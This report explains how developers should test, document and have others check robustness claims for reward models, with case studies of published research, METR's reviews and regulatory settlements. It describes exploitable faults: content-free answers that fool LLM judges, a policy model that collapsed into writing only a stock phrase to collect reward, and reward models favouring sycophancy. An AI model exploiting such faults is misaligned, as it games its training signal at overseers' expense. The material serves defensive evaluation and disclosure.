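The usual screen removes any training item that shares a run of words with a test prompt. Skywork used runs of 13 words. Shorter runs catch more copies but also more common phrases, and even at 13 words about 23% of the flagged items were false alarms. In its stricter search, Skywork looked for runs of 5 to 13 words in the responses as well as the prompts, and used a language model to filter out the false alarms.

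This kind of screen misses paraphrases. For example, a language model could rewrite "A farmer has 12 hens and sells 4 of them at the market. How many hens are left?" as "After selling 4 of 12 hens, how many does a farmer still own?" The two questions have the same answer but share no run of more than two words. Wang points out that in multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options or writing "a." instead of "A)" can be enough to hide a match. A clean result therefore rules out copying but not rewriting. The card should state the run length the developer used and which text they searched.

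When the training data is secret, testers can look for signs that a model has memorized the test. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave language models the first 80% of each mathematics problem and had them complete the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right answer on 58% of problems from MATH-500, an older benchmark, but on none from the AIME 2025 contest. A Llama model scored 2.8% and 0%. AIME problems are harder, which may explain part of the gap, but filling in the end of a problem and solving it 58% of the time strongly suggests memorization.

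A scalar reward model can't complete text, so for the example release the developer would have to run this probe on the base model. That could reveal test items the base model had memorised, but not items that entered later with the preference pairs. Wang's method works on the finished reward model. The developer removes a feature that shouldn't matter and checks whether one model's performance drops much more than that of related models.

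### Fresh prompts and private tests

Prompts written after training can't have leaked into the training data, and labelling responses to them can be inexpensive. Skywork's annotators needed between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. At those rates, labelling 1,600 new pairs would cost the developer of the example release between $160 and $1,120, plus the cost of collecting the prompts and responses. Specialist subjects such as law would cost more.

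Fresh prompts can change a ranking substantially. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) rewrote prompts from six public benchmarks into new, harder ones and collected responses from 20 language models. They compared ten reward models two at a time, using the response pairs on which the two disagreed most, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge which model was right. Skywork's recommended V2 model ranked last, matching Claude's choice in 24.9% of its comparisons, while Skywork's older Gemma 27B model ranked first with 91.6%.

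The test leaves out all the pairs on which the models agree, and the ten models' results average 50% because one model's win is usually another's loss. A score of 24.9% therefore doesn't mean that the model is wrong three times out of four. The choice of pairs also depends on how the researchers put the scores on a common scale, and a single AI judge gives the verdicts. So the result doesn't prove contamination, and it fits poorly with the human agreement that Skywork measured. It is still a good reason not to treat a high rank on public benchmarks as conclusive.

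RewardBench 2 used new human-written prompts, but once Malik and colleagues published them, other developers could train on them. A private test set stays independent for longer because developers never see the items. Wang recommends private test sets for some reward model benchmarks, citing Scale AI's SEAL leaderboard.

Private tests also have drawbacks. Outsiders can't spot bad labels, such as the edited answer about weekdays in Reward Auditor, and have to trust whoever keeps the test. The keeper can run open weights on its own computers, but testing a hosted model means sending the items to the developer. Repeated submissions also leak information. A developer who submits 20 versions and keeps the best has tuned against the test without seeing it, so the keeper has to limit attempts or publish all of them.

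### Registered plans and complete lists

A plan published before testing lets readers check that the developer didn't choose the benchmark, the measure or the margin to suit the results, much as the FDA can with drug trials. A dated page that lists the claim, the test data, the margin and the number of runs would be enough.

A developer can secretly run a public benchmark in an afternoon and publish a plan for it the next day as if the results were still unknown. To make this harder, the developer can first publish a digital fingerprint of the weights (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), then publish the plan, and only then collect the test pairs. The main drawback is a delay of days or weeks, though a developer who finds a fault during the test also has to report it and start again with new pairs.

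A list of every benchmark run shows what testing took place before the plan. It should include all the versions tested and any benchmark the developer tried but left out, just as readers of drug research need to know about unpublished trials. Developers who test automatically every few hundred training steps may have thousands of results, so they can give the number of runs and the range of scores, and put the full log in a separate file. The main drawback for developers is that the range will usually make the headline score look less impressive.

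### A reporting standard to borrow

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics. Tu and colleagues reran several published results in this field with the same settings for every model. One model had a reported score of 46.7% on AIME 2024 but averaged 30.9% over 32 attempts per problem. Of 14 scores they checked, 8 were lower than reported and 6 were higher, so selective reporting can't explain all the differences. Different prompts, dataset versions and ways of counting also changed the scores.

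They propose a minimum standard for such results, and most of it carries over to reward models.

| Requirement in the proposed standard | Version for a reward model card |
|---|---|
| The same number of attempts for the new model and its baseline, with results at each number | The same N for every reward model compared, with quality at each N |
| At least three random seeds, with the spread | At least three training runs, or the number of runs and their range |
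| If an AI judge is used, results under several judge prompts | The same for generative reward models and for AI-labelled test pairs |
| A search for overlapping text and a partial-prompt probe | The same search, with the probe run on the base model |
| At least one held-out test with no sign of contamination | Test pairs collected after the weights were fixed |
| Contaminated benchmarks labelled as tests of memory | Such scores kept on the card but not used to support a claim |

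The standard doesn't require a registered plan or a list of discarded runs, so a developer could meet it and still pick the most flattering benchmark. Both belong on a reward model card that makes a robustness claim. For the example release, an invented entry could read:

> We fixed the weights of version 1.0 on 2 March, published our test plan on 3 March and collected the 1,600 test pairs after that. During development we ran 14 versions on RewardBench 2. They scored between 69.8 and 73.1, and we released the highest-scoring one, so 73.1 is probably slightly too high. We ran no other benchmark. No training prompt shares a run of 13 words with a test prompt, but we did not search for paraphrases. The training data is not public.

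## How to report known failures and keep the record current

A developer who runs the tests described so far will usually find some faults, and users will find more after the release. It makes sense to require much weaker evidence for reporting a fault than for claiming robustness, because a false warning usually harms users less than a false claim. Drug companies likewise need much weaker evidence to add a warning than to claim a benefit.

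Suppose checking for a fault takes a user 3 hours, and missing it wastes 100 hours of training (both figures are invented). A warning that prompts the check is worth publishing if there is more than a 3 in 100 chance that the fault is real. A false claim of benefit does more damage than a false warning, because users who believe it skip the check and lose the 100 hours.

A low threshold could give readers too many weak warnings, though. Twenty warnings that each have a 5% chance of being right would take 60 hours to check and reveal one real fault on average. Most users would stop reading long before the end of the list and might miss the warning that was right.

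Model cards already contain many warnings, but most lack evidence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. About 75% had safety-specific fields, but these often held general disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", with no observed failures or test conditions. Lack of space is rarely the reason, since the median card is about 240 words long (*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, 2025).

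Specific limits are documented less often. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports finding technical limitations for 16.7% of about 98,000 models. The software used for the count evidently missed some entries, because it found no intended use for any model.

A warning should therefore require only one example that someone else can reproduce and a description of what triggers the fault. The developer doesn't need to know the cause or have measured the rate. A fault that one user found yesterday can qualify, but a vague statement such as "may produce undesirable text" does not.

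### What a failure entry contains

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The feature that leads to a wrong score, with an example pair |
| Frequency | The error rate with and without the trigger, the number of pairs, and how common the trigger is in ordinary responses |
| Severity | What goes wrong in each intended use |
| Versions | Those affected, those tested and found unaffected, and those not tested |
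| Mitigation | What reduces the failure, by how much, and what else it changes |
| Certainty | Whether the developer has seen examples or measured a rate, and whether anyone else has repeated the result |

Frequency is the easiest field to get wrong. Suppose a reward model picks the wrong response in 40% of pairs that contain the trigger, and 1 ordinary pair in 100 contains it. The fault causes errors in about 0.4% of ordinary comparisons. Readers need both figures, because the 40% alone makes the model look less reliable than it is on ordinary comparisons, and the 0.4% alone hides a fault that a policy model could learn to exploit.

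The mitigation field needs better evidence than the rest of the entry because it claims that a fix helps. A fix can also replace one failure with another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a preference for long responses can redirect training towards flattery or a confident tone. It cites two methods that weakened the link between length and score but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

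Finding faults to report can take little data. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used 50 response pairs to identify six possible faults in one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. Retraining three reward models on data aimed at such faults improved their results on two bias benchmarks and largely preserved their general accuracy.

### Failures that every card should address

Some faults are so common that a card should give a result for each one or state that the developer hasn't tested for it.

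#### Length and formatting

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with two versions of the right answer, one of about 171 words and a wordier one of about 477. The extra length changed how often each model picked the right answer. An older model favoured the wordier version, but several newer ones penalised it and sometimes preferred a shorter wrong answer. The newer models' developers had chosen training data to remove the old preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

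A developer therefore has to measure the direction of the bias rather than copy "prefers longer responses" from an earlier paper. Simple counts are enough to start with. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks, and any developer can compare both with existing scores.

The order of options matters too. When Fein and colleagues moved the right answer around a multiple-choice list, results varied by 2% to 28% across positions.

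#### Agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues also added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model could answer correctly. The models then preferred the response that agreed with the user 24% to 63% of the time. The rate was 31% for Skywork's recommended 8B model and 58% for Ai2's 8B model, and neither model's card mentions this.

Reward models' tendency to agree with users who are wrong is hard to remove. Fein and colleagues reduced length bias by finding the direction in a model's internal representation that separates long answers from short ones, and subtracting it before the model calculated the score. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method failed for agreement because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

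Gaebler and colleagues had more success with a reward model that adds up weighted criteria. The model rewarded flattery, although the written principles behind its training preferences discouraged it. Because flattery was a separate criterion, they could penalise it directly. Policy models trained with a larger penalty gave ratings that depended less on whether the user liked the text, even for types of text left out of training.

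#### Dialects

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used software to translate 1,843 preference pairs into African American Language, a variety of English. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points across 17 reward models, and the drop was significant for 12. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but after translation it scored the response that gave a PIN higher.

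The evidence is less clear on whether African American Language itself lowers reward model scores. All 17 models scored mainstream English higher when software had produced the dialect version. When people had written the texts, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher and nine scored African American Language higher. Unnatural translations may explain part of the difference.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in Standard English and African American Language, always with the correct answer. Eight models scored the two versions significantly differently, but the effects were small and changed direction between subjects. Standard English received higher scores on algorithm problems, and African American Language received higher scores on planning problems. A model card should therefore give results for each subject as well as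 each dialect.

#### Missing caveats and invented sources

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound response and a flawed one. For most of the pairs, two New York lawyers wrote or revised questions and sound answers about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then added one fault to each answer while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The remaining pairs came from an existing benchmark.

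The table shows how often eight open reward models preferred the sound response. The last two columns cover 2 of the benchmark's 13 kinds of fault: citing cases that don't exist, and removing words such as "likely" so that an uncertain conclusion looks certain.

| Reward model | All 13 faults | Invented sources | Missing caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 67.5% | 33.9% | 71.4% |
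| InternLM2 1.8B | 70.0% | 93.5% | 74.3% |
| GRM Llama 3.2 3B | 74.1% | 43.5% | 21.4% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.2 3B | 82.8% | 85.5% | 75.7% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 71.0% | 90.3% | 57.1% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B v0.2 | 84.1% | 85.5% | 62.9% |
| FsfairX 8B | 71.8% | 83.9% | 40.0% |
| InternLM2 20B | 79.9% | 98.4% | 77.1% |

GRM's 21.4% score comes from only 70 pairs, so the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 32%. The low score is unlikely to be due to chance, because the model also chose the flawed response in all 20 pairs set aside for developing a fix. Yet GRM was right every time on another legal fault, in which the response reverses who has to prove a claim. A user who saw only its 74% average would not know that it rewards false certainty.

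The proposed fix, also called HARVE, changes only the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation into a score. It compares flawed and sound responses in the pairs the model got wrong, then removes the part of the layer that responds to the difference. On the targeted faults, the eight models improved by an average of 24 points according to the paper's table, or 21 according to its text.

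A failure entry should also include the side effects of a correction. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the HARVE edit raised GRM's chat accuracy from 31.8% to 64.3% but lowered its mathematics accuracy from 36.2% to 28.9%. Liu, Bo and colleagues didn't train any policy models with the edited reward models, so a card could describe HARVE as a promising correction but not as protection during reinforcement learning.

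#### Answers with no content

Some generative reward models check a response against a reference answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report noticing a problem with these models when a training run collapsed. The policy model had begun to write only a stock opening phrase, which the reward model kept marking as correct. The researchers then tried ten responses with no content, some just a punctuation mark, on five sets of questions.

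| Judge | Average share marked correct | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with extra examples | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The fix was to add 20,000 examples to the 160,000 used to train the judge. Each added example was only the first sentence of a solution, labelled as wrong. The last three rows show that ordinary training as a judge had already removed most of the fault, and that the extra examples mainly improved the worst case. Agreement with human graders barely changed.

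Some plausible remedies raised the failure rate. When Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B reason before answering and took the majority of five verdicts, its average rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Larger models didn't reliably fail less often. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the developer of a newer one should rerun the test rather than quote these rates.

### How much to publish about an exploitable failure

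Publishing the exact trigger for a failure helps users test their own copy of a reward model, but it can also help someone cheat. The risk depends on who writes the responses. In ordinary training, they come from the user's own policy model, which can find a fault by trial and error without reading the card. The risk is greater when the reward model grades work from other people, such as competition entrants or data suppliers, because they can read the card.

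Zhao and colleagues published their whole list with the fix, arguing that developers can't build robust systems without identifying such flaws. Keeping the list secret might not have helped much, because a search for phrases with similar meanings found new ones that also worked, including one that fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of problems in a mathematics test.

Delaying disclosure gives a company time to repair a hosted judge, but not copies of open weights that users have already downloaded. If a reward model grades outsiders' work, a reasonable compromise is to publish the general trigger, the failure rate and the mitigation at once, and withhold the exact text that causes the failure for a fixed period, such as the 90 days common in software security. Users who need to test their copies can ask for the text privately. For other reward models, the developer should normally publish the example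 immediately.

The developer should also keep a few triggers private, so that later tests can tell a real fix from training on the published examples.

### Keeping the entries current

#### Reports from users

People who find a fault often don't know where to send it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults and incidents. The forms had between 4 and 20 required fields, and only three accepted anonymous reports. The researchers built an alternative with partners including Hugging Face. It has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and it can send one report to several developers.

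A small developer can put an email address on the card and ask reporters for the version, the prompt, both responses and both scores. The developer should also ask whether the reporter has already made the fault public, which helps in deciding how quickly to act. Longpre and colleagues found that question on only two of the existing forms. Hugging Face also lets users open public discussions and propose changes to a card, but a public discussion is a poor place to report an exploitable fault.

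#### Revisions and new versions

Drug companies have to keep their labels accurate, but Hugging Face doesn't require a model card at all (*Building a model card*). Developers can still commit to deadlines, such as 14 days to try to reproduce a reported fault and another 14 to add it to the card. A student may reasonably promise no support after graduation, as long as the card gives the date when support ends.

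According to Hugging Face's *Models Frequently Asked Questions*, each repository by convention holds one version of a model. Version 1.1 therefore normally gets its own card, which keeps its results separate from those of version 1.0. When the new version fixes a fault, the old card should still list the fault and link to the new card, because many users will still have the old weights.

*Silent Updates* (2026) has a useful checklist for updates to hosted AI services. It covers whether the provider names the exact version it evaluated, repeats the safety evaluation after an update, and publishes the new results. After updating a reward model, the developer should rerun every test in the failure entries, including tests for faults the update wasn't meant to change.

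Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a "new_version" field that developers can fill in on an old card. The old page then displays a link to the latest version. This depends on the owner's cooperation. In *add metadata for new version*, a staff member, davanstrien, proposed such a link for one model, and the owner accepted it. A similar proposal by victor, in *Point to newer version*, was still waiting in December 2024. The link shows only that a newer version exists, so a serious fault needs its own notice at the top of the old card.

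#### Derived models

Hugging Face has another field, "base_model", in which developers name the model they started from. The site uses this field to show a tree of related models, including compressed and fine-tuned copies. The developer of a faulty reward model can go through this tree and post a notice on each model's page, but will miss any model whose owner left the field blank.

The tree also leaves out the models most likely to have picked up the fault. A policy model trained on a reward model's scores usually has a different base model, so the tree doesn't link the two. Chae and colleagues want cards to disclose this kind of influence, including feedback from other AI systems. If policy model developers named the reward models they used, others could at least search for affected policy models by the reward model's name.

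*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests a more active method, in which a coordination centre labels each report and sends it to everyone subscribed to that label. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3. The startup that trained a policy model against the example release could subscribe to reports about version 1.0 without telling the release's developer what it had built.

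#### Withdrawal

If a fault makes a reward model unsuitable for one use but not for others, the developer can remove that use (reinforcement learning, for example) from the list of intended uses and explain why. If no intended use remains safe, the developer should withdraw the whole model.

A developer who withdraws a reward model should take down the weights, or restrict them to researchers, and keep the model card online with the date and reason for the withdrawal at the top. Deleting the page would stop new downloads from it, but would also remove the explanation that existing users need.

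### An entry for the example release

Suppose a user reports that the example release gives high scores to wrong answers padded with reassurance. The developer reproduces the fault and adds this invented entry to the card:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A wrong answer followed by several sentences of reassurance, such as "I have checked this twice". We link to 20 example pairs. |
| Frequency | With five such sentences added to the wrong answer, version 1.0 preferred it in 126 of 300 pairs (42%, 95% interval 36% to 48%). Without them, it did so in 45 (15%). About 1 in 100 responses from our three test policy models contains this much reassurance. |
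| Severity | Best-of-16 selection can return a wrong answer when a right one was available. At most about 15% of prompts are at risk. Reinforcement learning could make the padding much more common. We have not tested this. |
| Versions | 1.0 affected. We have not tested compressed or fine-tuned copies. |
| Mitigation | Deleting the reassurance before scoring reduced the errors from 126 to 48 of 300. Accuracy on our 1,600 ordinary pairs fell from 85.0% to 84.6%. |
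| Certainty | Measured on one set of mathematics questions. One language model wrote all the reassurance. We do not know the cause, and nobody outside our team has repeated the measurement. |
| History | Reported by a user on 4 May, reproduced on 9 May, added to this card on 12 May. |

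## Who should check the claims

According to the failure entry for the example release, nobody outside the developer's team has repeated the measurement. That is normal for reward models. None of the six model cards compared earlier lists an outside checker, and no agency reanalyses developers' raw data as the FDA does for drugs. Users can take the developer's word, rerun the tests themselves, or rely on someone else who has rerun them.

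### The possible checkers

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and individual checkers will differ.

| Checker | Access | Skill | Independence | Cost | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including discarded versions | High | None | Low | Can correct or withdraw the model |
| Users with the weights | Weights and card | Varies widely | Usually high, but some are competitors | Low for accuracy, high for training runs | Can publish results or stop using the model |
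| Benchmark maintainers | Weights and their own test data | High on their own test | High | Low per model | Can flag or remove a score |
| Model hubs | Weights, card and download counts | Good for automatic checks | Moderate, since hubs want uploads | Low per model | Can label or remove a page |
| Paid auditors | Whatever the contract allows | Varies | Depends on the contract | High | Can refuse to approve a claim |
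| Non-profit evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to | High, but few staff | Depends on funding and personal ties | Fairly high | Can publish, if the terms allow it |
| Public institutes | By agreement, sometimes by law | High | High | High, paid by taxpayers | Mostly advisory |
| Regulators | Can demand records | Often have to hire it | High | High, and slow | Can order changes and seek penalties |

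Anyone with the weights can test whether rewording lowers accuracy on a given set of pairs. Lambert and Wang both found problems with Skywork's models or data using only public material. But checkers need the developer's files to learn about discarded versions or collapsed training runs, and the developer decides who sees those files unless a regulator demands them. Reviewers with private access are scarce, so it makes sense to save them for questions that require the files and leave reruns of published tests to anyone who wants to do them.

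Benchmark maintainers are well placed to run every new model under one setup, which would avoid discrepancies like Skywork's two RM-Bench scores. They check only their own benchmark, though. Public institutes have the skill to check more, but those that test AI mostly look for dangerous abilities in the most capable models, so they are unlikely to prioritize a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

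Hubs such as Hugging Face can't rerun tests by hand on every upload, but they could do more than they do now by using software to check whether a card that uses the word "robust" links to test pairs and scores. A developer could pass this crude check with bad evidence, but the example release's original card would have failed it.

### What makes a checker independent

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outsiders who assess the AI company's work need expertise and shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions are sensible, but a checker can meet them all and still have signed an agreement that makes the check worthless. The terms that matter most are who pays, who chooses the tests, who may publish, and whether the checker sees the raw results.

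An audit is not necessarily unreliable because the developer paid for it. Drug companies pay for most of the trials that the FDA examines. The risk is much greater when the developer can also choose which finished audits to publish. Suppose an audit catches a false claim 80% of the time. A developer who commissions three audits and publishes only the most favourable has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting the false claim through, if the auditors' mistakes are unrelated. That chance falls to 20% if the developer publicly names one auditor beforehand and promises to publish the result whatever it is.

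If the developer chooses all the tests, an audit can be accurate and still mislead. In the invented layout test, an auditor hired to check only extra spaces would confirm the developer's result and miss the problem with tables. The auditor should therefore choose at least one of the changes to test, from those the stated use would involve.

If the developer can block publication of an audit, readers who see three favourable audits can't tell whether it blocked others. Some secrecy may be reasonable, for instance about training data, but the checker should at least be free to disclose that the developer removed something and whether a conclusion depends on it.

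Finally, summaries can hide important results. In the invented reinforcement learning test, an auditor who saw only the average of the three runs would approve the claim without learning that one run had collapsed.

### What METR learned from withheld material

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. The subject is far from reward models, but few other reviews show so clearly how access and publication rights affect the result.

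In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR how well Anthropic had ruled out dangerous misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. They worked only from the internal version of the August 2026 report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They said the report was "far from adequate" to rule out misalignment confidently.

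The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have followed every step of its argument and still formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, but a less scrupulous company with the same rights could have kept the review secret.

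The terms had changed by the time METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The assessment looks at how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's rights | Veto and redaction | Redaction |
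| METR's rights | None over redactions that it lists | To disclose that redactions took place, and whether findings depended on them |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

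With more access, METR could reach better-informed conclusions, but readers could check less of the reasoning behind them, so it would matter more whether METR deserves trust. SE Gyges argues that it does not in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. SE Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

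Outside reviewers lack legal power, but METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. A reviewer can evidently get a document changed without legal power, as long as the company cares about the reviewer's opinion.

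In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries instead that people are discussing audits before there is anything to audit. Companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control.

Reward models are an easier case, because a reviewer can check whether layout changes lower accuracy by less than 5 points on a stated population of pairs. A developer who has already released the weights also has less to protect. If the training data is private, a reviewer could search it for test items and publish only the number of matches. A reviewer with access to Skywork's 2025 data could have searched it for JudgeBench items, which Wang's outside test could detect only indirectly.

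### Workado's 98% accuracy

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive business practices, has already acted against a company that misused an open model's test results. The company, Workado, sold a detector that it said could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway, not Workado, had trained the model for an undergraduate thesis and published it on Hugging Face as RoBERTa-academic-detector.

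The students had used only research abstracts, half of them written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado advertised the detector for marketing text and other ordinary writing, and for the output of Claude, Bard and GPT-4 as well as ChatGPT. It also told customers that the training data included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Workado ran no tests on such text, and the 98.3% figure came from the students' tests on academic writing.

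The students had also published results for non-academic text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it correctly classified only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. An official quoted in the FTC's first announcement of the case said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is fair for AI-written text but too harsh for the detector as a whole, although Workado's claim was still badly wrong. If half the texts in the test were human and both figures come from the same run, the model correctly classified about 96% of the human texts.

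The FTC's *Decision and Order* became final in August 2025. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It may not make claims about how well its AI detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them at the time, and that evidence must be sufficient when weighed against everything else known on the question. The order also lists the records that Workado has to keep:

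- the test protocol, the test data and the reasons for choosing the measures
- steps taken to avoid overlap between training and test data
- the reasons why the test data suits the expected uses
- statistical analyses, including preliminary ones
- any evidence in its possession that contradicts the claim, for five years after it last makes the claim

A reward model developer could adopt this list almost unchanged.

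The remedies are mild. The order requires no fine or refund, though Workado could face civil penalties for breaking it. Workado must email its customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. The FTC approved the order 3–0, and it lasts 20 years.

The order also doesn't require outside testing. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wanted the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing. The FTC replied that evidence can include such testing but that the order was already adequate. Customers may not see the evidence either. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a duty to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order doesn't include that duty, although its definitions still refer to such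 a provision by title.

It is not yet settled how much evidence is enough. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a note to clients, the law firm Crowell describes the standards for AI performance claims as still developing and expects them to require information about both testing and training.

The complaint names only Workado, which took a figure that applied within the model's validity limits and advertised it for uses outside them. The students had stated what they trained the model on and published its poor results next to its good ones, and the FTC used those results to show that Workado's claim was false. This should mildly reassure developers who worry that disclosing poor results will get them sued.

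### Pieces Technologies' error rate

Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate", meaning the rate of serious errors, of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 the Office of the Texas Attorney General announced that its investigation had found the company's accuracy figures "likely inaccurate", and that they might have deceived hospitals.

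If a company checks n summaries and finds no severe errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true error rate is about 3/n. Zero errors in 10,000 summaries would rule out only rates above 30 in 100,000. Supporting an advertised rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error, and someone competent would have to check each one.

Besides the size of the test, the definition of a severe error was a difficulty because it affects the reported rate. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the agreement requires Pieces to clearly define any such measure in its marketing and explain how it calculated the result. Pieces must also give customers documentation of the training data, the intended uses, the known or reasonably knowable limitations, and the kinds of misuse that could make errors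 more likely. This documentation is close to a good model card, although the requirement to provide it came only after a state investigation.

Pieces paid no penalty and "vigorously denies any wrongdoing". It told The HIPAA Journal that it had reported its error rate accurately, that the agreement does not mention the safety of its products, and that the industry has no shared way to classify such errors by severity. The agreement lasts five years, but Texas can end it after one year at the company's request. Because the case ended in a voluntary agreement, no court ruled on whether the error rate was accurate.

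### Whether any law covers a reward model released alone

Both companies sold a product, whereas most reward models on Hugging Face are free to download. The recent laws written specifically for AI developers mostly cover much larger models.

| Law | Applies from | Main thresholds | Covers the example release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Significant generality; extra duties for models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ training operations | Almost certainly not |
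| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ training operations; most duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | No |

The EU law defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model qualifies, as a rule of thumb, if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. A scalar reward model outputs a number, so it shouldn't qualify, however large it is.

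The question is harder to settle for a generative reward model, because it writes text. But under the same guidelines, a developer who modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on the provider's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. At roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, training an 8-billion-parameter base model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²³ operations. Further training on a million preference pairs of 2,000 tokens each would add about 10²⁰ operations, just over 0.01% of the original compute.

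Even a reward model that did qualify could benefit from the Act's open-source exemption. If the licence is free and open and the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use, the developer need not prepare the technical documentation for regulators or the information for companies that build on the model. Those are the documentation duties most relevant to a robustness claim. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, but these have little to do with robustness. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

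California's threshold is about 140 times the compute of that 8-billion-parameter base model. SB 53 counts the compute of a base model together with later fine-tuning, so a reward model built on one of the largest models could in principle cross it. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a claim that scores stay stable when bullet points are added does not concern that risk. The Illinois law goes furthest on outside checks. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

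Ordinary consumer law is therefore the most likely to apply. The FTC can act against deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce", which could plausibly include a free model that a company uses to attract customers. That phrase is less likely to cover a student's hobby project, and the FTC's authority generally doesn't extend to true non-profits. Neither Workado nor Pieces tested these limits. For now, a US or European developer can call a free reward model "robust" on its model card without first showing anyone evidence.

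### Approval, audits, replication and liability

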